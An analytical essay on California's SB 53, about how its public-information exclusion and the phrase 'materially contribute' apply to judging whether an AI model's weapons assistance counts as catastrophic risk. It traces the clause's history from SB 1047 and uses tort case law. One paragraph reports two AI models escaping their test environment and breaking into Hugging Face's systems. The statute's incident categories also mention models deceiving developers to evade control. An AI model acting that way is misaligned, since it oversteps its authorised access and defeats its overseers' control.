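# Counterfactual Baselines for Judging AI Weapons Assistance under California SB 53

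## What SB 53 requires and where public information comes in

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. One such risk is that a model gives someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The definition excludes any risk from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

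Suppose a user asks a model about a weapon, and the model replies with several correct facts, all of which are also in a textbook at a public library. If the textbook presents the information in much the same way, the risk from that information falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however alarming the exchange may look. If the facts are scattered through the book, or are in a form the user could not have followed, it is much less clear whether the risk falls outside the definition.

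### Who the law covers and what they must do

The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is an AI model of any size that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

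A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes, among other things, the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, and how it handles risk from its internal use of models. The company must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

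Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The public would normally find a judgement about weapons assistance in these summaries. *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the risk summaries as a requirement for all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only of large ones.

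Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law can therefore apply to a model before any customer has used it.

Finally, all frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of incident:

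- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

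### The definition of catastrophic risk

The definition is one long sentence, and it is easier to handle in pieces. All of the following must hold:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. It arises from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.
3. The risk is that this activity will "materially contribute" to harm on a large scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion worth of property damaged or lost.
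4. The harm comes from "a single incident".
5. In that incident a frontier model does at least one of three things. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; or it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the conditions cover storage, a developer must consider what a thief could do with a copied model as well as the answers its customers receive. The phrase "materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only or main cause of the harm. The harm must come from a single incident, so a hundred incidents with one injury each do not meet the threshold that one incident with 51 injuries would. A separate clause excludes a fall in a company's share price from lost property, according to the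 full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

The conditions are also cumulative. Expert-level weapons help is a catastrophic risk under the statute only if it would be part of an incident large enough to pass the statute's threshold. This is sometimes unclear in summaries of the law. The FPF explainer lists the casualty threshold, weapons assistance, unsupervised crime and evasion of control as four separate items, so readers might think any one of them is enough and treat all expert-level weapons help as a catastrophic risk, whatever its likely scale.

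The Act does not define "expert-level assistance." The term could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that lets the user perform as an expert would. Help can meet the first standard without meeting the second, because a beginner may be unable to use even an excellent explanation from an expert.

SB 53's whistleblower protections, in the Labor Code, contain a second version of the definition. In the AGORA text, it is nearly identical to the main definition but refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. An employee whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can therefore raise concerns about a smaller model that the company's own reports don't have to discuss. Both versions contain the exclusion for public information.

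### The three exclusions

The definition excludes three sources of risk even where everything above holds. One is lawful activity of the federal government. Another is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The third, the public-information exclusion, matters for the library case. It excludes risk from information in a model's answers if the same information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, as long as the other source is not a foundation model.

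Each part of that wording has to be satisfied. The model's output must contain information, and the public must be able to get that information elsewhere in a form close to the one the model gives. The other source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its chatbot's answer merely by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same one.

The library textbook is publicly accessible and is not a foundation model, so the remaining question is whether the model's output is in a substantially similar form. If the textbook states the facts together on one page and the model paraphrases that page, the exclusion clearly applies. If the model instead gathers the facts from nine chapters, puts them in order and explains what the textbook's author assumed the reader knew, a developer can no longer assume that the form is substantially similar, even though every fact is public.

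Two cautions apply even in the easy case. First, excluding an answer because a library book contains it removes one risk but does not clear the model, since the developer still has the model's other abilities to assess. Second, the answer might have fallen outside the definition anyway, because it was not expert-level or could not have contributed to harm on the required scale. The reason matters because a finding that help is below expert level may not hold for the next model, whereas the book will still be available.

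### What depends on the definition

SB 53 does not forbid a model from giving weapons help or a company from releasing a model that does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators before the final votes, describes a bill that sets no particular standards and requires developers only to disclose whether and how they address catastrophic risks.

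Critics regard this as the law's main weakness. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is right about the statute's own requirements, but a large developer must also comply with its own framework. If it commits there to hold back any model above a certain threshold and releases one anyway, it breaks the law and faces a civil penalty. ARI accepts that companies are bound by their commitments, but replies that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. That seems correct too, though the company would have to justify the change publicly. Other laws also continue to apply, so an answer about weapons that doesn't violate SB 53 may still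 be unlawful.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a company has to assess, disclose and report, because the term appears in nearly every duty: the thresholds in the framework, the summaries in the transparency report, the summaries of internal use, and two of the four kinds of critical safety incident. If a developer decides that the public-information exclusion covers some body of weapons information, the risk from that information falls outside all of them. Even if the information later led to harm, that harm would not, on the statute's wording, come from a catastrophic risk, so the developer would not have to report it on that ground. The developer may still choose to write about the information, and the Act encourages disclosure beyond the minimum.

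In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident was unrelated to weapons, but it showed how the law's definitions can exclude a serious event. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, in the state's view, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the incident categories depend on injury, death or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a break-in of this kind need not injure anyone. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and in August it called for an amendment to cover models still in training or evaluation.

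Developers can read the public-information exclusion too generously or too strictly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, with companies disclosing information and government bodies checking it. The state loses that evidence if developers apply the exclusion whenever a few related facts are online, but if they never apply it, their reports will be full of chemistry already found in textbooks.

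In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released on 18 November, the Governor of California set out recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals are not yet law. If the Legislature adopts them and keeps the present definition of catastrophic risk, a judgement about public information could affect much more than what a company writes in a report. The Act requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year, completing the first review by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or its exclusions.

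### Terms for the comparison

People who argue about the exclusion use several terms that are not in the Act. A household example with invented numbers can illustrate all of them.

Some parents lock the television at ten o'clock with a code. The manufacturer's free online manual explains in dense print how to reset the code. A chatbot also explains it and answers follow-up questions. Suppose that in 100 households with one teenager each, 50 of the teenagers try to get past the lock in a given month. Twenty succeed if they have only the manual, and 35 succeed if they also have the chatbot.

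The *baseline* is the situation without the model, against which we measure the model's contribution. Here it is a teenager with the manual. If we instead chose a baseline without the manual, in which perhaps 5 teenagers succeed by guessing, the same chatbot would look far more important.

*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance when they have the model. Among the teenagers who try, the success rate rises from 40% to 70%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. *Marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at the baseline. For a household picked at random, the risk of late-night television rises from 20% to 35%, so the marginal risk is 15 points. The figures differ because risk depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed. If the chatbot's friendly manner led another twenty teenagers to try, with the same rate of success, marginal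 risk would nearly double but uplift would not change.

An *absolute standard* judges how good the model's help is, regardless of what else is available. If a chatbot explains how to reset a television at least as well as a television engineer would, its help is expert-level, even if the user has the manual. A *comparative standard* judges how much the model adds to what is already available. If the manual were as clear and responsive as the chatbot, the chatbot would add nothing. SB 53 has elements of both, since "expert-level" describes the help itself and the public-information exclusion takes other sources into account.

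An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without going through the company that made it. Suppose the teenagers already have such a model, and 33 of the fifty succeed with it. If the baseline includes that model, the new chatbot accounts for two extra successes instead of fifteen. A developer releasing a new model would benefit from this comparison, but the words "a source other than a foundation model" are a strong reason to doubt that SB 53 allows it.

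## Which parts of the test are absolute and which are comparative

SB 53's test for weapons assistance has an absolute part, a causal part and a comparative part, and anyone applying it has to keep them separate. Four questions cover the ground:

1. Is the model's help expert-level?
2. Would the developer's activities with the model materially contribute to harm on the scale the Act requires?
3. Does the risk come "from" information that the model outputs?
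4. Is that information already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model?

Weapons assistance poses a catastrophic risk only if the help is expert-level and would materially contribute to such harm. A risk that meets both conditions counts unless it comes from information that is already public.

The Act does not say which part of the test to apply first. It is safer to describe the model's help and then check how much of it public sources account for. An evaluator who starts with public availability, because a search engine seems to settle it in minutes, may find every fact from a conversation online and stop there, without considering what the model did with those facts.

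"Expert-level" reads as an absolute standard because the phrase doesn't refer to other sources. Suppose a law worded like SB 53 treats restarting a town's stopped tower clock as the catastrophe. "Expert-level" assistance would then be assistance at the level of a clockmaker. But the phrase could also mean that the user ends up performing like an expert. In that case, an evaluator has to allow for what the user could already do, since a clockmaker who consults a chatbot will perform like a clockmaker anyway.

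"Materially contribute" is causal because it connects the model to the restarting of the clock. The exclusion is comparative. It compares the model's output with other sources, and as worded, it does not require a developer who relies on it to show that this user would have opened the manual.

### What counts as a material contribution

The Act does not define "materially contribute". The natural place to look for a meaning is tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, where courts regularly decide questions of causation. The simplest test is *but-for causation*, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A chatbot that guides someone through a clock repair is a but-for cause of the clock's restarting if she would otherwise have given up, but not if she would have borrowed the manual and finished the same afternoon.

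California uses a somewhat wider test, under which jurors decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which a 12-year-old boy who could not swim drowned during a lake outing with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence had not caused the death. The trial judge had given the jurors an instruction that combined a but-for test with the term "proximate cause". The Supreme Court disapproved the instruction and preferred the substantial-factor test, because "proximate cause" could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest in time or place. In one experiment, 23% of subjects misunderstood the term, and some took it for "approximate cause".

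The current model instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

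Judges omit that sentence when two causes operated independently and either alone would have been enough. Suppose our repairer has a chatbot on her laptop and a clockmaker on the telephone, each giving complete instructions. The clock would still restart if either one were removed, so neither is a but-for cause. Under the substantial-factor test, a jury can still find that both were causes. A manual that stayed on the library shelf was available but played no part, so a developer who points to it has to argue that she would have used it.

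*Mitchell* also mentions two situations that the substantial-factor test handles better than the but-for test, and both could arise with AI models. In the first, a similar but not identical result would have followed without the defendant. For example, a weapon-maker without the model might have caused a smaller or later attack. In the second, the defendant clearly contributed, but insignificantly, like someone who throws a lighted match into a forest fire.

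The Supreme Court of California continued to use but-for reasoning after *Mitchell*. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), a couple sued their lawyer over the terms on which they had left their company, without trying to prove that the other side would have agreed to better ones. The court required them to show that the loss would not have happened but for the lawyer's negligence, since the case did not involve independent causes that were each enough to produce the loss. It reasoned that causation always involves "comparing historical events to a hypothetical alternative".

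So "materially contribute" also involves a comparison, at least if the phrase has its tort meaning. It compares outcomes, while the exclusion compares outputs, so the two can give different answers. An impatient user might restart the clock only because the chatbot repeated a page of the manual that he would never have looked for. The chatbot is a but-for cause of his success, but the risk is still excluded because the page is public.

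A contribution to harm must be more than "infinitesimal" or "theoretical", as the Supreme Court of California repeated in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997). The case concerned a shipyard worker who died of lung cancer after breathing asbestos from many manufacturers' products. Nobody could tell whose fibres had started the disease, so the court held that a plaintiff need only show that a manufacturer's product was a substantial factor in the worker's total dose, and hence in his risk of cancer. The jury had assigned 1.2% of the fault to the manufacturer that appealed.

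SB 53 covers something close to a contribution to risk, so *Rutherford* is the nearest tort analogy. But the state's Court of Appeal later warned in *Kumaraperu v. Feldsted* (2015), excerpted by the legal research site Alexi, that an event can enable harm without being a substantial factor in it. If a chatbot translated the bus timetable for the repairer, she might never have reached the tower without the translation, but few people would say it contributed materially to the repair.

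The weapon-maker's guilt does not excuse the model's assistance. Under *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), the Judicial Council's instruction on multiple causes, a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) provides a defence based on a third party's later misconduct, but only if, among other conditions, a reasonable person would consider that conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. It is hard to see how this defence could apply to SB 53's weapons provision, because "assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon presupposes that someone else creates or releases it.

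### How far tort law carries over to a disclosure statute

Courts may give the causal words in SB 53's definition a different meaning from the one they have in tort law. Tort law is used to determine who pays for a harm after it happens, while the definition is used to determine what a company must assess and disclose beforehand. The AGORA text of the Act also provides that only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties.

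They have done so before. The Supreme Court of California's *South Coast Framing v. WCAB* (2015) concerned a carpenter who died from a combination of drugs, some of which a doctor had prescribed for a work injury. A medical examiner guessed that one of those drugs accounted for about 1% of the cause, but said any figure was speculative. An appeal court overturned the family's award because it found that the drug was not a "material factor". The Supreme Court reversed. The statute covers an injury that "proximately causes" death, but workers' compensation does not depend on fault, and a contributing cause is enough.

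This supports both sides of the argument over SB 53. A purpose of informing the public favours a low threshold, as does a clause requiring courts to construe the Act liberally. But the court treated "material factor" as a stricter standard than "contributing cause", and SB 53 contains the word "materially", so a developer can fairly argue that a bare contribution is not enough.

The tort standard of proof fits less well. A plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100 people restart clocks with a chatbot's help, and 80 of them would have managed without it. For a randomly chosen member of the group, there is only a 20% chance that the chatbot made the difference, so a claim about that person would fail. Yet the chatbot accounts for 20 extra restarts. A developer assessing risk in advance is interested in those 20, and would be wrong to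 report none just because no single case passes 50%.

SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk", but the risk need not be probable. FPF contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

The chatbot contributed materially to twenty restarts if a material contribution must be a but-for cause, but it may have contributed materially to all hundred if substantial help is enough. The Act's whistleblower provisions contain an explicit but-for test. Once an employee has proved a "contributing factor" in retaliation, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. I think this is only weak evidence that the Legislature deliberately left such a test out of "materially contribute", partly because the drafters needed explicit words in the whistleblower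 provisions to move the burden of proof onto the developer.

### Two readings of the whole test

On an absolute reading, a model that gives expert-level weapons help and would materially contribute to a disaster poses a catastrophic risk, regardless of what other sources offer. The exclusion is a narrow exception for information the public already has. The wording supports this reading, since "expert-level" has no baseline for comparison, and the comparison with public information appears only in a list of exclusions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the public-information clause as one of several exemptions legislators added to meet opponents' concerns, which suggests that the definition would otherwise have covered risks from public information.

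The comparative reading treats the entire definition as a test of what the model adds. Its best evidence is in the same committee analysis. A working group that Governor Newsom convened had recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The committee quotes this recommendation and presents the definition of catastrophic risk as a way of carrying it out. If causation is always comparative, as *Viner* holds, the exclusion looks like one application of a general principle. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains a predecessor bill that Newsom vetoed. It similarly says that the bill's exclusion left only marginal risks and that judges would often consider whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

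Courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes some of its words unnecessary. The Supreme Court of California once rejected a commission's reading of a transport law because, under that reading, deleting the phrase "between points" would not have changed the result. The comparative reading seems to have the same defect, because if "materially contribute" already excludes every risk that other sources could equally well have produced, there is little need for a separate clause about public information.

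Its defenders have two answers. One is that the Act repeats itself elsewhere. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", although the main definition already requires a material contribution. The other is that the rule against surplusage has limits. In *People v. Rizo* (2000), which Alexi also excerpts, the state's Supreme Court called it only a guide, which courts will not use to defeat legislative intent. The case of the impatient user also shows that the public-information clause would have some effect even alongside a but-for test.

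The comparative reading cannot easily explain the exclusion's limits. The Legislature confined the exclusion to information available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. None of those limits would matter if a developer could instead argue that its model adds nothing to what people can get elsewhere. The developer could, for example, cite a rival's open-weight model under "materially contribute", even though the exclusion does not allow that model as a source. It would be much odder for the Legislature to set limits that another phrase cancels than to repeat a requirement.

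Defenders of the absolute reading can also answer the working group. According to the committee, each capability in the definition would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. This suggests that legislators themselves made the comparison with older technology when they chose which capabilities to list, and that a developer need not repeat it for every model. The absolute reading is therefore better, provided that "materially contribute" keeps its causal meaning. A developer may show that its model's part in any attack would be trivial, or that the same attack would have happened anyway, but it may not treat the existence of other sources alone as proof of either.

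### Whether the exclusion empties the rule

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, much of it public. A developer could argue that whatever its model outputs about weapons must therefore already be publicly available somewhere, so the exclusion for risk from public information always applies. On this argument, the weapons provision would cover almost nothing.

The premise is too strong, because models can produce things that nobody has published. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a specialised drug-design system, not a chatbot, to favour toxicity, and some of the compounds it proposed were new. Still, much expert help consists of applying well-known facts properly, and a rule that covered only discoveries would not cover that help.

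A better reply is that the Act's weapons provision covers "assistance", whereas the exclusion covers "information that a frontier model outputs". In *People v. Trevino* (2001), the Supreme Court of California said that materially different language on the same or related subjects normally signals a difference in meaning. Here the two words are in the same definition. A clockmaker who stands beside a beginner can assist her in ways that books on clocks cannot, by noticing that she has put a wheel in backwards, choosing the next step, and telling her when to stop. An AI agent that orders the parts or operates a machine tool gives assistance that is not information.

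The committee similarly wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model can synthesize that information and guide the user. If the exclusion covered guidance whenever the underlying facts were public, the bill would not cover the risk that the committee used to explain it.

The exclusion for publicly accessible information does not cover a chatbot telling the beginner that her wheel is in backwards, because no public source contains that fact about her wheel. This holds even if all of a chatbot's assistance counts as information, as one might argue because a chatbot outputs only text. The distinction between information and assistance matters more when every sentence of the answer is already in print and the help lies in selecting and arranging them. The result then depends on what counts as a substantially similar form.

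Assistance in the ordinary sense, such as handing someone a page from a manual, also can't be enough to put a risk outside the exclusion. If it were, the exclusion would never apply to weapons help. The exclusion must at least cover a model that delivers public information much as the public source does. If a model provides more than that, an evaluator should set aside what the public source supplies and consider whether the remaining help is expert-level and could still contribute materially to harm.

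### Four cases

The tower clock can show how the answers combine. Assume in each case that restarting it would be harm on the required scale.

Suppose a clockmaker has published a complete repair guide for this clock, clear enough for a beginner, and the chatbot reproduces it. The help is expert-level and public. It may also contribute materially, since the user might never have found the guide. But all the risk comes from information in the guide, so the exclusion removes that risk. If the user then sends photographs and the chatbot corrects her work, the guide no longer accounts for all the help, and the evaluator has to assess the corrections separately.

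Now suppose there is no such guide. The chatbot works out from the user's photographs and measurements why the clock stopped, and directs the repair. Textbooks explain every principle it relies on, but none contains the diagnosis or the repair plan. This help is expert-level and not public, so the risk remains if the contribution is material. The two readings can give different results here. Suppose a clockmaker across the street would have given the same help for a small fee. On the comparative reading, his availability counts against the risk. On the absolute reading, he matters only if the user would have gone to him, and he does not trigger the exclusion, because his willingness to help is not publicly accessible information.

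If the chatbot only explains that the clock needs winding, as a leaflet in the tower does, the help is basic and public. It is not "expert-level", so the evaluator does not need to consider the exclusion. But the evaluator should look at the whole conversation before concluding this, because fifty simple answers, each given at the right moment, may amount to supervision by an expert.

Lastly, the chatbot has learned from a private letter in its training data that the key to the tower is under a flowerpot. This information is basic but not public. The user could not have got in without it, so the chatbot is a but-for cause of the restart, and the exclusion does not help the developer. But telling someone where a key is takes no clockmaking skill, so the help is not expert-level. A wholly comparative test would count this as a large contribution, but the Act's weapons provision does not cover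 it. The answer would be less certain if only clockmakers knew the secret, because passing on a specialist's private knowledge may itself be expert-level help.

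## How the comparison was written into the law, 2024 to 2026

California legislators tried three other comparisons, and for a time used none, before settling on the public-information exclusion in SB 53. The three earlier comparisons were in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener authored both bills. SB 1047 applied to "covered models", broadly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, in later versions, at a cost of more than $100 million. New York has since copied SB 53's wording into its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

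| Version | Comparison with other sources | What the baseline contains |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 16 April 2024 | Harm must be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Everything except covered models |
| SB 1047, committee amendments, 18 June 2024 | Excludes harm from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" | Public information from any source |
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | Excludes harm from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get from anything but a covered model or its derivatives |
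| SB 53, July 2025 | None in the definition of "dangerous capability" | No stated baseline |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | Excludes risk from information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" | Public information in a similar form from anything but a foundation model |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same words as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

### From difficulty to public information

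In the April 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), most duties depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to enable a listed harm, such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. The baseline was a world without covered models but with everything else, including books, search engines, paid experts, ordinary tools and smaller AI models.

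Suppose again that restarting a tower clock is the catastrophe. Trade journals in the public library describe the whole repair in language that only clockmakers can follow, and a chatbot rewrites it as plain instructions. If a clockmaker across the street would do the job for a small fee, restarting the clock is hardly more difficult without the chatbot, so the chatbot would have no hazardous capability under the April text. The developer could not have made the same argument by pointing to a rival's covered model, because the baseline excluded covered models.

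A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's requirements, even before training the model, if it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability with a margin for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee's amendments removed the exemption.

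The same amendments contained the bill's first exception for public information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the difficulty test was too broad. It wrote that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors (in California, the outside organisations that promote a bill) explained that they had meant to exclude only information that was easy to find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced the difficulty test with an exclusion for harm from information that a model outputs if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible".

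This amendment removed the clockmaker across the street from the baseline, because his willingness to help is not public information. But it favored a developer who relied on the journals, because they were in a public library and the amended text did not require that a beginner could understand them or that they resembled the chatbot's instructions. It also did not limit the kind of source, so another AI model could have counted.

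The committee called its solution "imperfect" because advanced AI would in effect get some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites against liability for what their users post. Another reason was that information online might have come from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

The final version narrowed the exception in two ways. The information had to be reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, and it had to be accessible from sources other than a covered model or a derivative of one (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The second limit partly addressed the committee's worry about AI sources, but a smaller chatbot trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still count as a source if it was not derived from a covered model.

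Nathan Calvin explained the phrase "ordinary person" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that the exception should not cover information accessible only to people with highly specialised skills, such as an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. His explanation treats the skill needed to use information as part of access to it, so the clock journals would no longer help the developer. The bill's wording alone is less clear, because an ordinary person can take a journal off a library shelf without understanding it.

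Calvin also described a change to the bill's causal language that would make a developer responsible only for harm that its model "caused or materially enabled". If someone turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one just as easily from scratch, the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm. This change kept part of the idea behind the April test but moved it from the definition of a dangerous model to the question of causation, where the bill would leave the ordinary tort standard in place.

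### SB 53 without an exclusion

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The passages of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53 do not mention public information. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

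This report recommended a focus on marginal risk. Its baseline, as quoted by the committee, is "prior technologies". The phrase defines the baseline by time period instead of listing sources, and it fits a library or a search engine better than a competitor's current model. The recommendation does not specify whose abilities to compare, how large a difference matters, or whether a foundation model becomes a prior technology once people are used to it. It also covers risk in general, while the later exclusion in SB 53 covers only information.

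SB 53 had no such exclusion for public information in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing reproduces a definition of catastrophic risk that used a separate term, "dangerous capability". A foundation model had a dangerous capability if it could, among other things, provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The committee's amendments did not add an exception for public information. A chatbot that repeated a complete public guide to the clock would have had a dangerous capability if its help was expert-level, although a catastrophic risk still required a material contribution to harm.

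The July text weakens an argument for reading the whole of SB 53's test as comparative. That argument relies on a September statement by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the definition of catastrophic risk carries out the marginal-risk recommendation. But the committee had already said this in July, when the definition contained no exclusion. It reasoned even then that the listed capabilities used to require expert knowledge, so it did not need an exclusion to connect the definition with marginal risk.

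The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept most of that passage in its September analysis. It added a sentence about a new amendment on share prices but did not mention the new public-information exclusion there. So even after legislators added the exclusion, the committee did not present it as the way to carry out the working group's recommendation.

### Who asked for the exclusion

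The request probably came from industry. The July analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces a letter from a coalition of trade groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, that opposed the bill unless it was amended. The coalition complained that the definitions covered existing risks, including capabilities widely available from ordinary software. It wanted developers' safety protocols to exclude several categories, including "publicly available data", "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation" (apparently a slip for federal operations).

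Those three items closely match the three exclusions in the September text: public information, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and lawful federal activity. The coalition had also objected that the bill used too many overlapping terms and that it covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. The September amendments merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" and limited coverage to a single incident.

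This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it does not show who drafted the clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the changes only to "opposition concerns". The drafters could also have drawn on the final SB 1047, which already had exclusions for public information and for combinations with other software. SB 53's supporters seem not to have asked for the change. In a letter that the committee reproduced in July, the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies credited SB 53 with implementing four recommendations from the California Report, but did not list marginal risk among them: published safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

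The coalition called it "critical" that SB 53 align better with the marginal-risk standard, and it asked for an unconditional exclusion for publicly available data. Legislators instead excluded information only if it was available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer who now argues that its model adds little to what people can already do is asking for something close to the standard the coalition requested, which the Legislature did not write into the bill. Neither request appears in the committee's excerpts from the coalition's September letter.

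### What changed in September 2025

The amendments of 5 September adapted the comparison in the final SB 1047. They removed the reference to an ordinary person, required the publicly available information to be in a substantially similar form, and excluded all foundation models as sources, rather than only covered models.

The clock journals show the effect of the first two changes. Under SB 1047, a developer had to ask whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from them. Under SB 53, it asks whether the journals are publicly accessible and whether their form is substantially similar to the chatbot's plain instructions. The journals are publicly accessible. The developer may well fail both tests, but for different reasons. If the journals explained the information simply but scattered it across forty years of back issues, the older test would depend on how hard it is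 to find it all. The newer one would also depend on whether forty years of articles resemble a single set of instructions.

The summaries that legislators received suggest that the similarity must be close. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its list of recent amendments, described the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a publicly available source. The floor analysis that the committee supplied for the full Assembly's vote uses the same phrase. "The same" is stricter than "similar", so a developer will find it hard to argue from these documents for a loose comparison. But the enacted word is "similar", and a one-line summary is a poor reason to read it as "the same".

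The third change looks deliberate. The July bill referred to foundation models throughout, and the September amendments changed most of the main provisions to refer to frontier models. The amendments also added the exclusion, which uses both terms. It covers information that a *frontier* model outputs and disqualifies any *foundation* model as the other source. The word "foundation" cannot be left over from July, because the July bill had no exclusion. Under this wording, the smaller chatbot that could have counted under SB 1047 no longer does if it meets the definition of a foundation model.

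Neither the committee's analysis nor the floor analysis explains why the Legislature dropped the reference to an ordinary person, why it excluded every foundation model as a source for comparison, or what counts as a similar form. The committee held its hearing six days after the amendments and noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### New York adopts the same words

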